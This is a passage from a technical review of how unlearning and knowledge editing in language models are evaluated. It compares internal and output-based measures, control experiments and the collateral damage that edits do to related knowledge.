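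Comparing sparse features would also be a poor test of whether CRISP removed the target. CRISP trains the model to suppress particular features in a dictionary, so those features should be inactive afterwards, but the knowledge may survive in directions outside the dictionary. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed form, and they leave resistance to extraction attempts for future work.

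### Features that split or merge concepts

All these studies treat each feature as standing for one concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no dictionary gives the one correct list of concepts. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, which showed that it had been missing information. Others were finer versions or combinations of features it already had. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs, and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as scientist, Germany and famous person.

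Their example of coloured shapes shows how dictionary size can affect our judgment of an edit. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because each object then needs only one active feature instead of two. If an edit removes only blue, one of the six features in the small dictionary stops activating, and the edit looks targeted. In the larger dictionary, the features for blue square, blue circle and blue triangle all stop activating, so the same edit seems to have damaged shapes too.

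Feature absorption, described by Karvonen and colleagues, can cause errors in the other direction. It affects concepts where one implies another, as pig implies mammal. An SAE can use fewer active features if its pig feature represents both concepts and its mammal feature stays inactive on pigs. If an edit then removes the pig concept but preserves the mammal concept, the mammal feature will start to activate on pigs. A researcher would see this neighbouring feature grow stronger even though the model's representation of mammals had not changed.

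*Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that an SAE whose dictionary is too small mixes concepts that tend to occur together. A target concept and its neighbours often occur together, so the feature for one is especially likely to contain part of the other.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models represent some concepts, such as days of the week, colours and temperatures, along curves and surfaces rather than as separate directions. An SAE tends to cover such a shape with many overlapping features, each active over part of it. A feature that responds to Wednesday may also respond to Tuesday and Thursday, so silencing it would weaken all three. SAEs from different training runs can divide the same curve differently and reconstruct it equally well, so the apparent number of damaged features depends partly on chance.

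These objections most weaken conclusions about single features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that work together. For an edited model, one can also add up the changes in all the features before interpreting them, by computing D × (edited code − original code). In the coloured-shapes example, this sum points away from blue with any dictionary. The three silent features also encoded shape, but the activations still contain a shape, so other features encode it instead if the dictionary can represent it. If it cannot, the loss appears as reconstruction error. Repeating the calculation with several independently trained SAEs would show how much the result depends on the dictionary. SAE-Audit lacks this check because it trained only one SAE at each place.

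## How the measures compare when the right answer is known

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edited model, and usually nobody knows the model's true state well enough to say which is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the measures on models whose training history they control. If a measure can't distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one that wasn't, there is little reason to trust it on an edited model.

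### Thirty models that learned the facts and thirty that did not

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from the TOFU biographies. They fine-tuned 60 models from Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty learned the facts about all 200 authors, and the other thirty never learned those about the 20 in the forget set. A measure might separate the two groups by the style of the training text instead of the facts, so they used three versions of the forget-set material in each group.

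| Version | Models that learned the facts | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original questions and answers | Nothing about these authors |
| 2 | Paraphrased answers | Wrong answers to the same questions |
| 3 | Biographies of the authors | Biographies of random celebrities |

Training each version at five learning rates, and saving the model at two points, gave 30 models per group.

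Faithfulness is the AUC, the probability that a measure gives a higher knowledge reading to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1. Each group has 30 models, so the AUC is based on 900 pairs.

Lee and colleagues used this design to compare their depth score, which is based on patching, with 19 other measures. Sixteen of these use only the model's outputs. The other three are CKA, Fisher information and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer's activation to measure how probable the fact's tokens already are at that layer. Lee and colleagues turned each of the three into a score for how far a model has moved from the original towards the retrained model.

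### Two tests of stability

A measure should also give steady readings when someone tampers with the model. Lee and colleagues made 150 edited models with eight unlearning methods and tampered with them in two ways. They compressed the weights to 4 bits, and they fine-tuned the models for one pass through the forget set. The two scores are

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R = 1 − |Δ − Δ₀| / (|Δ| + |Δ₀|)

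where m and m′ are the knowledge readings before and after compression, Δ is the change in the edited model's reading after relearning, and Δ₀ is the same change in the retrained model.

Compression adds no knowledge to a model, so the reading should stay the same. Relearning teaches the model the facts, so the reading should rise, but no faster than in a model learning them for the first time. If the reading rises by 0.6 in the edited model and 0.2 in the retrained one, R is 0.5. The faster rise suggests that the edited model still held knowledge that the measure had not detected.

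Dorna and colleagues penalised only readings that rose too much. Lee and colleagues penalise changes in both directions, because compression can also make a model's writing worse and lower its score without removing any knowledge. A measure that always gave the same reading would pass the compression test, so Lee and colleagues combine stability with faithfulness using harmonic means. The table shows the four internal measures and three of the output measures.

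| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score (patching) | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

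Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, and ROUGE counts the words that the model's output shares with the correct answer.

CKA ordered only about 583 of the 900 pairs correctly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model's geometry can change while its knowledge stays the same. Facts about 20 authors probably also account for little of the variation in the activations, and CKA is least sensitive to directions along which the activations vary little. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result for Fisher information to its dependence on the path that training took. Both measures used a retrained model as the reference, so having the right reference does not guarantee that a measure will order the pairs correctly.

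The depth score's lead is less certain. Its inventors ran the comparison, on one benchmark and one model with a billion parameters. By a standard approximation, an AUC near 0.95 from two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gap between the depth score and the truth ratio. Results also differed between the two studies. Exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly, scored 0.90 for faithfulness in the study by Dorna and colleagues and 0.817 in the study by Lee and colleagues. The truth ratio was almost as faithful as patching and requires no access to activations, but its poor relearning score suggests that it often misses suppressed knowledge.

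None of the twenty measures is a trained probe or a comparison of sparse features, so their reliability on this test is unknown.

Lee and colleagues suggest a depth score of 0.77 as the threshold for calling a target erased, and the readings that best separate the two groups fall on either side of it. In Song and colleagues' relearning tests, a model that scored 0.81 barely recovered, while one that scored 0.76 recovered much more. The threshold falls between these scores, but two models are too few to validate it.

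### How a shifted representation misleads the logit lens

The two best internal measures disagreed about the "historical fiction" fact described earlier, in a model trained to say it didn't know. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and patching gave 0.209. The table shows the per-token drop in the fact's log-probability at some layers. For the lens, the drop is the difference from the original model's reading at the same layer. Layers are numbered from 0 to 15.

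| Layer | Lens, retrained | Lens, edited | Patching, retrained | Patching, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 0.838 | 0.088 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.299 | 0.299 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 1.713 | 0.436 |

At the last layer the two methods agree, because only the output step remains. A fall of 0.436 leaves each token with about 65% of its original probability, compared with 18% for the retrained model. The edited model therefore retains enough of the fact to continue the answer when given its beginning.

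At layers 7 to 13, however, the edited model's lens reading is as low as the retrained model's or lower, so each of these layers counts as fully erased. Patching shows that the information is still there, because the original model loses far less when given the edited model's activations than when given the retrained model's.

Suppose the output step reads a fact from the first of two coordinates, and a late layer adds the second coordinate to the first. At a middle layer, the original model represents the fact as (2, 0), the retrained model has (0, 0), and the edited model has (0, 2). The lens reads only the first coordinate, so it gives zero for both the retrained and the edited model. If we patch the edited activation into the original model, the late layer turns (0, 2) into (2, 2) and the output step reads 2, as it did before the edit. A refitted probe would also recover the fact from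 the second coordinate.

At layer 13, the lens reading falls 2.7 times as far in the edited model as in the retrained model, so the fact looks less likely in the edited model than in one that never learned it. Clean removal would not cause this excess, but the erasure score does not show it because Lee and colleagues clip the ratio at 1, as they do in the depth score.

### Healthy models cannot test for damage

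All 60 models in the faithfulness test came from ordinary fine-tuning, and none had been edited. The test can therefore show whether a measure detects knowledge, but not whether it can distinguish careful removal from general damage. A measure that gave every broken model a perfect erasure score could still have an AUC of 1. The test also cannot show how often an edit shifts a representation and makes the lens give a wrong reading, as happened with "historical fiction".

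The stability tests use edited models, but both studies exclude any model that keeps less than 80% of the original's utility or that the measure does not class as unlearned. Dorna and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy a model that had lost so much utility. When they removed the utility filter, the measures became less stable under compression, so the filter excludes models on which the measures do worse. Utility is also an average, so a model could pass the filter after losing most of what it knew about the authors closest to the target.

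Dorna and colleagues' ranking of eight unlearning methods shows how damage can be mistaken for success. Gradient difference scored 0.97 on forgetting, far overshooting the retrained model's 0.31. It ranked first on forgetting and utility alone, but last once they added a privacy score that rewards closeness to the retrained model.

The depth score may have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues ranked one model from each method by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The UnDIAL model had the highest depth score of the eight, 0.871, but an overall score of 0.103. Its low privacy score explains only part of this, because the formula implies that either its forgetting score or its utility was below 0.09. If forgetting was that low, the answers were still almost intact by at least one output measure, and the depth score was wrong. If utility was that low, the edit had ruined the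 model's general knowledge or fluency, and the depth score did not reflect the damage.

### A control group damaged by noise

To find out whether a measure can recognise targeted removal, researchers could compare each edited model with one that they have damaged at random until it is equally bad at the target:

1. Measure the edited model's average loss on the forget set.
2. Add random noise to the original model's weights, and increase it until the loss on the forget set is the same.
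3. Repeat with several random seeds.
4. Apply every measure to the target, its neighbours and the control concepts in both kinds of model.

If a measure gives the edited and noisy models the same reading on the target, it may be detecting only poor performance. The depth score would probably fail this test, since noise can easily move activations far enough to produce a clipped ratio of 1. Readings on neighbours and control concepts should then separate the two models. Noise should damage both kinds of concept, while a targeted edit should leave the controls intact and remove from neighbours only what they share with the target. If an edit damages neighbours as much as noise does, targeting has brought little benefit.

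Neither Dorna and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues included such models. Other work uses noise for different purposes, though some of it would help in building the control. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives a recipe for graded damage that mixes each weight with random noise, with separate settings for the proportion of noise and its size. This is one step in an unlearning method, and the damaged model is then trained to imitate an unlearned one. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to selected weights to strengthen forgetting. One of its comparisons trains a random selection of weights, which tests how well the method chooses weights but does not match the damage to the target.

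*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) strengthens the case for a noise control. It argues that unlearning by preference optimisation, the family that includes NPO, amounts to injecting random noise into the model's representations of forget-set text. If so, such an edit differs from random damage mainly in where the noise falls, and measuring only the target can't distinguish the two.

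### Planting knowledge in chosen weights

Another way to know the right answer is to decide in advance where a model will store the target. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this with invented people's email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights in most of the model. When they continued training two OLMo language models, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The models could not memorise the details when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

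Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much it had changed, or by how far it had reversed the change made when the knowledge was planted. Some of their scores also subtract the change that the same method makes in a model with no knowledge planted in those weights, which removes the ordinary noise of training. Precision is again an AUC, the probability that a random forget-set weight has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. For each method, they report the most favourable score.

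The table shows the results of removing email addresses from the model with 7 billion parameters. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose which parts of the model to edit. OracleGrad is gradient difference with the correct weights supplied. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the fourth is in percentage points.

| Method | Forget-set tokens correct | Retain-set tokens correct | Probability of retain-set answers | Change in MMLU | Precision |
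|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, the three practical methods had precision between 0.500 and 0.516, barely better than chance. Each also did damage that some of the usual tests would miss. MemFlex's model still ranked every correct retain-set token first, but the probability it assigned to the answers had fallen almost to zero. SimNPO preserved the retain set perfectly, probably because its training included that set, but lost 29 points on MMLU's general questions. OracleGrad avoided both kinds of damage with a very simple method, so the target could be separated from the rest.

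This separation is partly artificial, because Boglioni and colleagues put the forget and retain sets in different weights. The test is also harsh on methods that choose whole components, because the random scattering gives every component about the same share of forget-set weights, so no choice of component can improve the score. The retain set is lenient, though. It always covers a different kind of detail from the forget set, because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets covered the same kind. The test therefore leaves out other people's email addresses, the closest neighbours of the target.

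Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and counted how many forgotten people's details leaked in 200 attempts. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked least and SimNPO came next, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a lot. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, despite its low precision. Imprecise edits are therefore not always easy to reverse, although general damage may explain some of this resistance in the larger model, where SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points.

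### Reading concepts from the weights

LACUNA requires a specially trained model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for concepts in the weights of ordinary models. They used the value vectors of the MLP layers, the fixed vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix gives a score for every token, and for some vectors the highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one concept, as with a vector whose top tokens include "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". Unlike a probe or a patch, this method needs no input text, because it measures what the weights would contribute if the model used them.

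Llama 2 7B has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues filtered them automatically, had GPT-4 rate how clear each concept was, and checked the best ones by hand. They then added noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the noise changed the model's answers about that vector's concept but not about five other concepts. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B.

The table shows how several edits affected Llama 2. The first column of numbers gives the overlap between a vector's top tokens before and after the edit. The other columns measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of its original answers. Needle damages the concept's vector directly.

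| Edit | Top tokens | Answers about the target | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, trained to give an empty response | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference and RMU greatly changed the model's answers but left the concept vectors almost untouched. They also disturbed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about the target. This combines suppression with diffuse damage, like halving every vector in the three-dimensional example. By contrast, Needle had little effect on other concepts but caused only partial forgetting, presumably because the model also stores the concept elsewhere.

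Damaging a randomly chosen concept vector left answers about the target almost unchanged, so Needle's effect depends on which vector it damages. This control is similar to the noise control described above, but it matches the number of vectors damaged rather than the loss on the target. Some of Needle's selectivity is built in, because Hong and colleagues had discarded any vector whose damage affected other concepts.

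An intact vector is only weak evidence that the model can still use the concept, because the edit may have stopped earlier layers from activating the vector. Hong and colleagues therefore measured the activation of ten vectors while the model answered questions about their concepts. The average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after editing with gradient difference, so the edited model was still using the vectors. An automated jailbreak raised the average to 3.51 in the edited model and 4.02 in the original. The jailbreak seems to strengthen the concept in either model, and it works on the edited one because the vector is still there to activate.

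## How damage spreads to related knowledge in language models

In LACUNA, OracleGrad could spare other knowledge because the experimenters had confined the target knowledge to known weights. Ordinary training does not confine concepts this way, so they share both directions and weights.

### Two concepts on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this sharing in a very small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input *x* has 16 features. Each is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. The network squeezes them into four numbers, *h*:

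h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Sixteen directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, so this is a small example of superposition. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, have opposite directions on the same axis, and *h* carries only the difference between them. This works fairly well because A and B rarely occur together. ReLU lets A's output respond to one side of the axis and B's output to the other.

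Suppose the target is B, and A should survive. If two directions of length 1 have dot product ρ, any linear edit that deletes one and keeps the other exactly in place must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The edit that took (x, y, z) to (0.75y, y, z) in the three-dimensional example achieves this minimum. The target and neighbour there had a dot product of 0.6, which gives a factor of 1.25. The factor rises to 2.3 at a dot product of 0.9 and to 7.1 at 0.99, so the closer the two directions are, the more a clean edit amplifies anything else along the stretched direction. When the directions are exactly opposite, no clean edit exists.

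The table compares three ways of removing B, with results averaged over 30 models. The AUC here compares B's output on inputs with and without B.

| Edit | AUC for B | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

A model that always answered zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the first two edits destroyed A along with B. Training B's output towards zero did not harm A, because the encoder E stayed fixed and each output has its own row of U and its own bias.

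But that edit was only suppression. In 100 such models, restoring B's old bias, a single number, raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.815. B had still been raising its own score, but the new bias kept the score below zero, so ReLU set it to zero. Freezing the encoder guarantees that the representation survives, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also shows that suppression does much less damage than removal when the target shares an axis with something worth keeping.

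Replacing B's hidden score with its absolute value made the output larger, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the output rose more for A than for B. Anyone trying to restore a forgotten concept therefore needs test inputs that do not contain it.

### When the other outputs wear the target away

The result changes if the encoder can learn too. When the encoder trained as fast as the rest of the network, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias no longer helped. To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues unfroze the encoder in the suppressed models and trained them further on different parts of the loss. The last two columns give the AUC of probes for B.

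| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Decision-tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

The loss aimed at B barely changed B's representation, which shrank because of the other features. B occurs independently of them, so its contribution to *h* is noise in their predictions, and training reduces that noise. The paper proves, for a simplified case, that the loss B adds to the other outputs grows with the square of its contribution along the directions those outputs depend on. B's contribution along other directions adds no loss to those outputs, so training them does not shrink it.

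Even then, a decision-tree probe detected B with an AUC of 0.718. Adding a little noise to *h* lowered the AUC to 0.506, so the remaining signal was weak.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave in the same way. If language models did, training on a retain set would gradually erase the target only if the target appeared in the retain texts. Developers usually try to keep the target out of those texts, which corresponds to the third row, where B's vector did not change.

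In another set of autoencoder runs, the encoder learned its own directions. A and B became nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 under the setting that most strongly kept them from occurring together. That setting also changed how often each feature occurred, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that concepts may share an axis because they seldom appear together, whatever their meanings. An evaluator who chooses neighbours only by meaning could miss such concepts.

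### Six models with biology kept apart

If shared representations cause the damage, a model with less sharing should be damaged less. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by training six 254-million-parameter language models on the same Wikipedia text and varying how far biology was separated from everything else.

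A small part of each layer is set aside for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP units. Under a procedure called selective gradient masking, biology articles update only this part. The procedure switches the biology part off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles update the whole model as usual. The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

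To check that this worked, the researchers compared the final-layer activations for biology with those for other subjects. All three of their measures showed more separation as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. Then they made every model unlearn biology by three methods:

- weighted gradient ascent, which pushes hardest on the tokens the model predicts most confidently and also trains on the retain set
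- weight divergence, which trains on the retain set while driving the weights away from their original values
- RMU.

The table compares the models after they had forgotten the same amount, measured as a 0.4 rise in loss on biology text. A rise of that size makes each token about a third less likely on average. The table shows how many times more damage the ordinary model suffered than the most separated ones.

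| Method | Retained subjects | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

The adjacent subjects were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They are damaged more than the retained subjects because they are closest to biology and because the unlearning methods never train on them, so nothing in the loss protects them. In every model, RMU damaged them so little that the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference.

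This is better evidence than earlier studies offered, because the data and the unlearning methods stay the same and only the model changes. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training may have altered more than entanglement. Masking was designed to concentrate a subject in a few weights, so the separated models may be easier to edit more because biology has its own weights than because the activations are separated. The study also had only one model at each level of masking, and its five random seeds varied only the unlearning. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, which does not fit a smooth trend.

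The experiment measures forgetting by the loss on biology text. It therefore shows that separation reduces the damage forgetting does to other knowledge, but not whether biology was removed or suppressed.

### Editing near the input or near the output

How much concepts share also varies with depth. Early layers do general text processing that every later computation depends on. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used languages to show how this affects unlearning. They applied RMU at either layer 2 or layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The target was school chemistry and the retain set was history and law, both only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives percentage accuracy, and its bottom rows cover the four languages left out of the unlearning data.

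| Language | Chemistry, before | Layer 2 | Layer 30 | History and law, before | Layer 2 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 2 | 86 | 84 | 63 | 84 |
| Spanish | 74 | 2 | 74 | 66 | 43 | 66 |
| Portuguese | 74 | 0 | 72 | 58 | 36 | 58 |
| German | 68 | 0 | 69 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| French | 78 | 0 | 76 | 63 | 10 | 63 |
| Hindi | 64 | 1 | 65 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Italian | 80 | 2 | 76 | 62 | 0 | 62 |

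The edit at layer 2 erased the model's knowledge of chemistry in all seven languages, but it also erased its knowledge of history and law in the four languages that the retain set did not cover. As with the adjacent subjects in the biology experiment, the damage was worst where there was no retain data.

The questions have four options, so a model that had never learned chemistry would score about 25% by guessing. The score of 0% to 2% at layer 2 suggests that the model no longer gives a usable answer at all, so Li and colleagues are too generous in calling this result successful erasure. The effect was at least partly selective in English, where the model could still answer most history questions, but in German or Italian it looks like general breakdown.

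The edit at layer 30 did almost nothing, leaving English accuracy at 86%. According to the paper, earlier layers have already retrieved the chemistry by then, so the knowledge stays encoded whatever happens near the output. This is plausible, but a late edit can normally at least suppress an answer, so this one may have been too weak to affect the later computation. The comparison shows that the depth of an edit matters a great deal, but it covers only two layers and one method, which is too little to conclude that every late edit would fail.

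Li and colleagues recommend editing the layers in between, where the same sentence in different languages produces similar activations. They measure this similarity with CKA and also score how strongly the activations cluster by language. In Llama 3.1, these measures identify layers 8 to 23. They report that editing there produces near-perfect forgetting and preserves general abilities. They cite the logit lens as evidence that the knowledge is actually removed, but the "historical fiction" fact showed that this evidence is weak.

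*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tested an unlearning method based on preference training on Qwen2.5-7B. It found that unlearning in one language generally had little effect on retain-set accuracy in other languages, although forgetting did carry over between languages. The collapse at layer 2 therefore probably reflects the location and strength of that edit.

### How far closeness predicts the damage

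A linear model shows why damage should fall mainly on what is close to the target. Gradient ascent on one example, with activation *f*, moves the weights only along *f*. The prediction for another example, with activation *q*, then changes in proportion to the dot product *q* · *f*. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves that the expected extra squared error, compared with retraining, is approximately proportional to

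(q · f)²

A neighbour with a dot product of 0.6 would suffer four times as much as one with 0.3.

The same paper proves that, in unlearning with random labels, training on the whole retain set at the same time can bring the model back into agreement with the retrained one on the retained examples, but not on new examples that lie partly along the forgotten directions. A perfect score on retain data used in training is therefore poor evidence about related examples outside that data. The paper's experiments use image classifiers, so evidence for language models has to come from elsewhere.

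In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from two language models, using gradient ascent, NPO and UnDIAL. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same topic and least on passages from other topics. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions about the passages, which the researchers used only for this combination.

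| Passages | Average rise in perplexity | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 2.9 points |

The ordering fits the theory, but perplexity also more than doubled on topics unrelated to the target (last row), and accuracy there fell almost as much as on the same topic. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in perplexity on unrelated topics was more than half the rise on the forget set. Most of this damage is general, and closeness to the target explains only the additional damage on closer topics. With the two gentler methods, perplexity rose by a factor of no more than 1.65 even on the forget set.

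Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they divided the rise in log-perplexity on the evaluation set by the rise on the forget set. They trained regression models to predict this ratio from properties of the texts, and tested them on topics left out of the training. One version used only the relation between the two sets' average embeddings. An embedding is a vector, produced by a separate model, that represents the meaning of a passage. The other version used 80 properties, including length and variety of wording. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage on Llama.

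| Unlearning method | Closeness only | All properties |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UnDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Closeness accounts for about 12% to 36% of the variation in ranks, based on the squared correlations. It can help decide which topics to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. The paper also reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UnDIAL, which are hard to reconcile with 0.59, so the contrast between the two columns is more trustworthy than the exact values.

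Closeness in a separate embedding model may also differ from closeness inside the model being edited. *RepSelect* (2026) measures how much of the effect of unlearning one fact carries over to others. Between facts about capital cities, 84% of the effect carried over. About 50% carried over to translations of the original fact into German and Spanish, which have similar words for "is", and little carried over to Russian and Portuguese translations. For a different kind of statement, such as that water contains hydrogen, the figure was 7% to 10%. Unlearning thus affected a different fact in the same sentence pattern more than the same fact in another language, even though a translation is closer in meaning.

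In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) measured how close facts were by the similarity of their activations. They removed facts taken from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, and tested facts at least four links away. Among the quarter of retained facts least similar to the targets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, the edited Llama 3 8B gave the right answer a probability of 0.85. Among the most similar quarter, with an average similarity of 0.61, the probability was 0.75. As expected, it was lower for the more similar facts. However, the comparison has no figures from before unlearning, so the model may already have been less sure of those facts.

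They also prove that some movement near the target is unavoidable. A change to the weights moves an activation by an amount that depends on the input, and similar inputs respond similarly. If the target's activation moves by *m*, then to a first approximation a neighbour at distance *d* moves by at least

m − L · d · s

where *s* is the size of the weight change and *L* limits how quickly the response can vary between inputs. With *m* = 2 and *L* · *s* = 4, a neighbour at distance 0.25 must move by at least 1. Beyond a distance of 0.5 the formula gives no minimum, but it does not promise that distant facts stay still. Nor does movement always mean damage, as the rotated model showed.

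The best evidence that closeness identifies facts at risk is that it can be used to protect them. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that retained examples whose activations lay nearer the forget set lost more of their original wording. They then changed training to sample the nearest retained examples more often. The score on questions about neighbouring knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting barely changed. Some of the harm to neighbours was therefore avoidable, and distance in activation space was good enough for choosing which examples to sample more often.

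### One edited fact and a ring of entities

The damage depends on how far an edit has to move the target, as well as on how close the related knowledge is to the target. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* using knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of deleting it.

Researchers invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three random circular orders. Each fact states which entity comes one to four places before or after another in a given order, giving about 49,000 facts in all. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of these facts. It recalled between 94% and 99% of them, and its activations formed a ring that matched the circular order.

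They then changed single facts with ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix. In simplified form, ROME adds a term *ukᵀ* to the matrix, where *k* is the layer's input for the edited entity and *u* is the change needed to produce the new answer. For another entity with input *k′*, the layer's output changes by

(k · k′) u

Every entity whose input overlaps with *k* therefore moves in the same direction, and a larger correction moves them all further. This overlap is the same dot product that governed the damage from gradient ascent.

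To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entities before the edit (D₀) and after it (D):

R = ‖D − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The table shows the average effect of replacing one correct answer with an entity one to four places away. The recall figures are for a circular order that the edit was supposed to preserve.

| Places between old and new answer | R | Change in recall, percentage points |
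|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 |

Moving one answer by two places destroyed most of the model's knowledge about the other entities, while moving it by one place did little harm. Nishi and colleagues call the larger distortions representation shattering. Even edits meant to correct the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average, and distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy across those edits.

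Whether the broken ring causes the loss is less certain. If the values of R are plain ratios, as the formula implies, they are surprisingly large. Rearranging the entities without changing their overall spread could never give more than √2, about 1.41. A value near 21 means the distances grew about twentyfold. The edit may have been so large that it disrupted the later computation, which would explain both the distortion and the lost recall. Making random changes of the same size to the same weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

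The pattern also appeared in Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model that represents the months of the year roughly as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers one, two or three months too early. The further the answers were from the truth, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test unrelated to months. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the small transformer.

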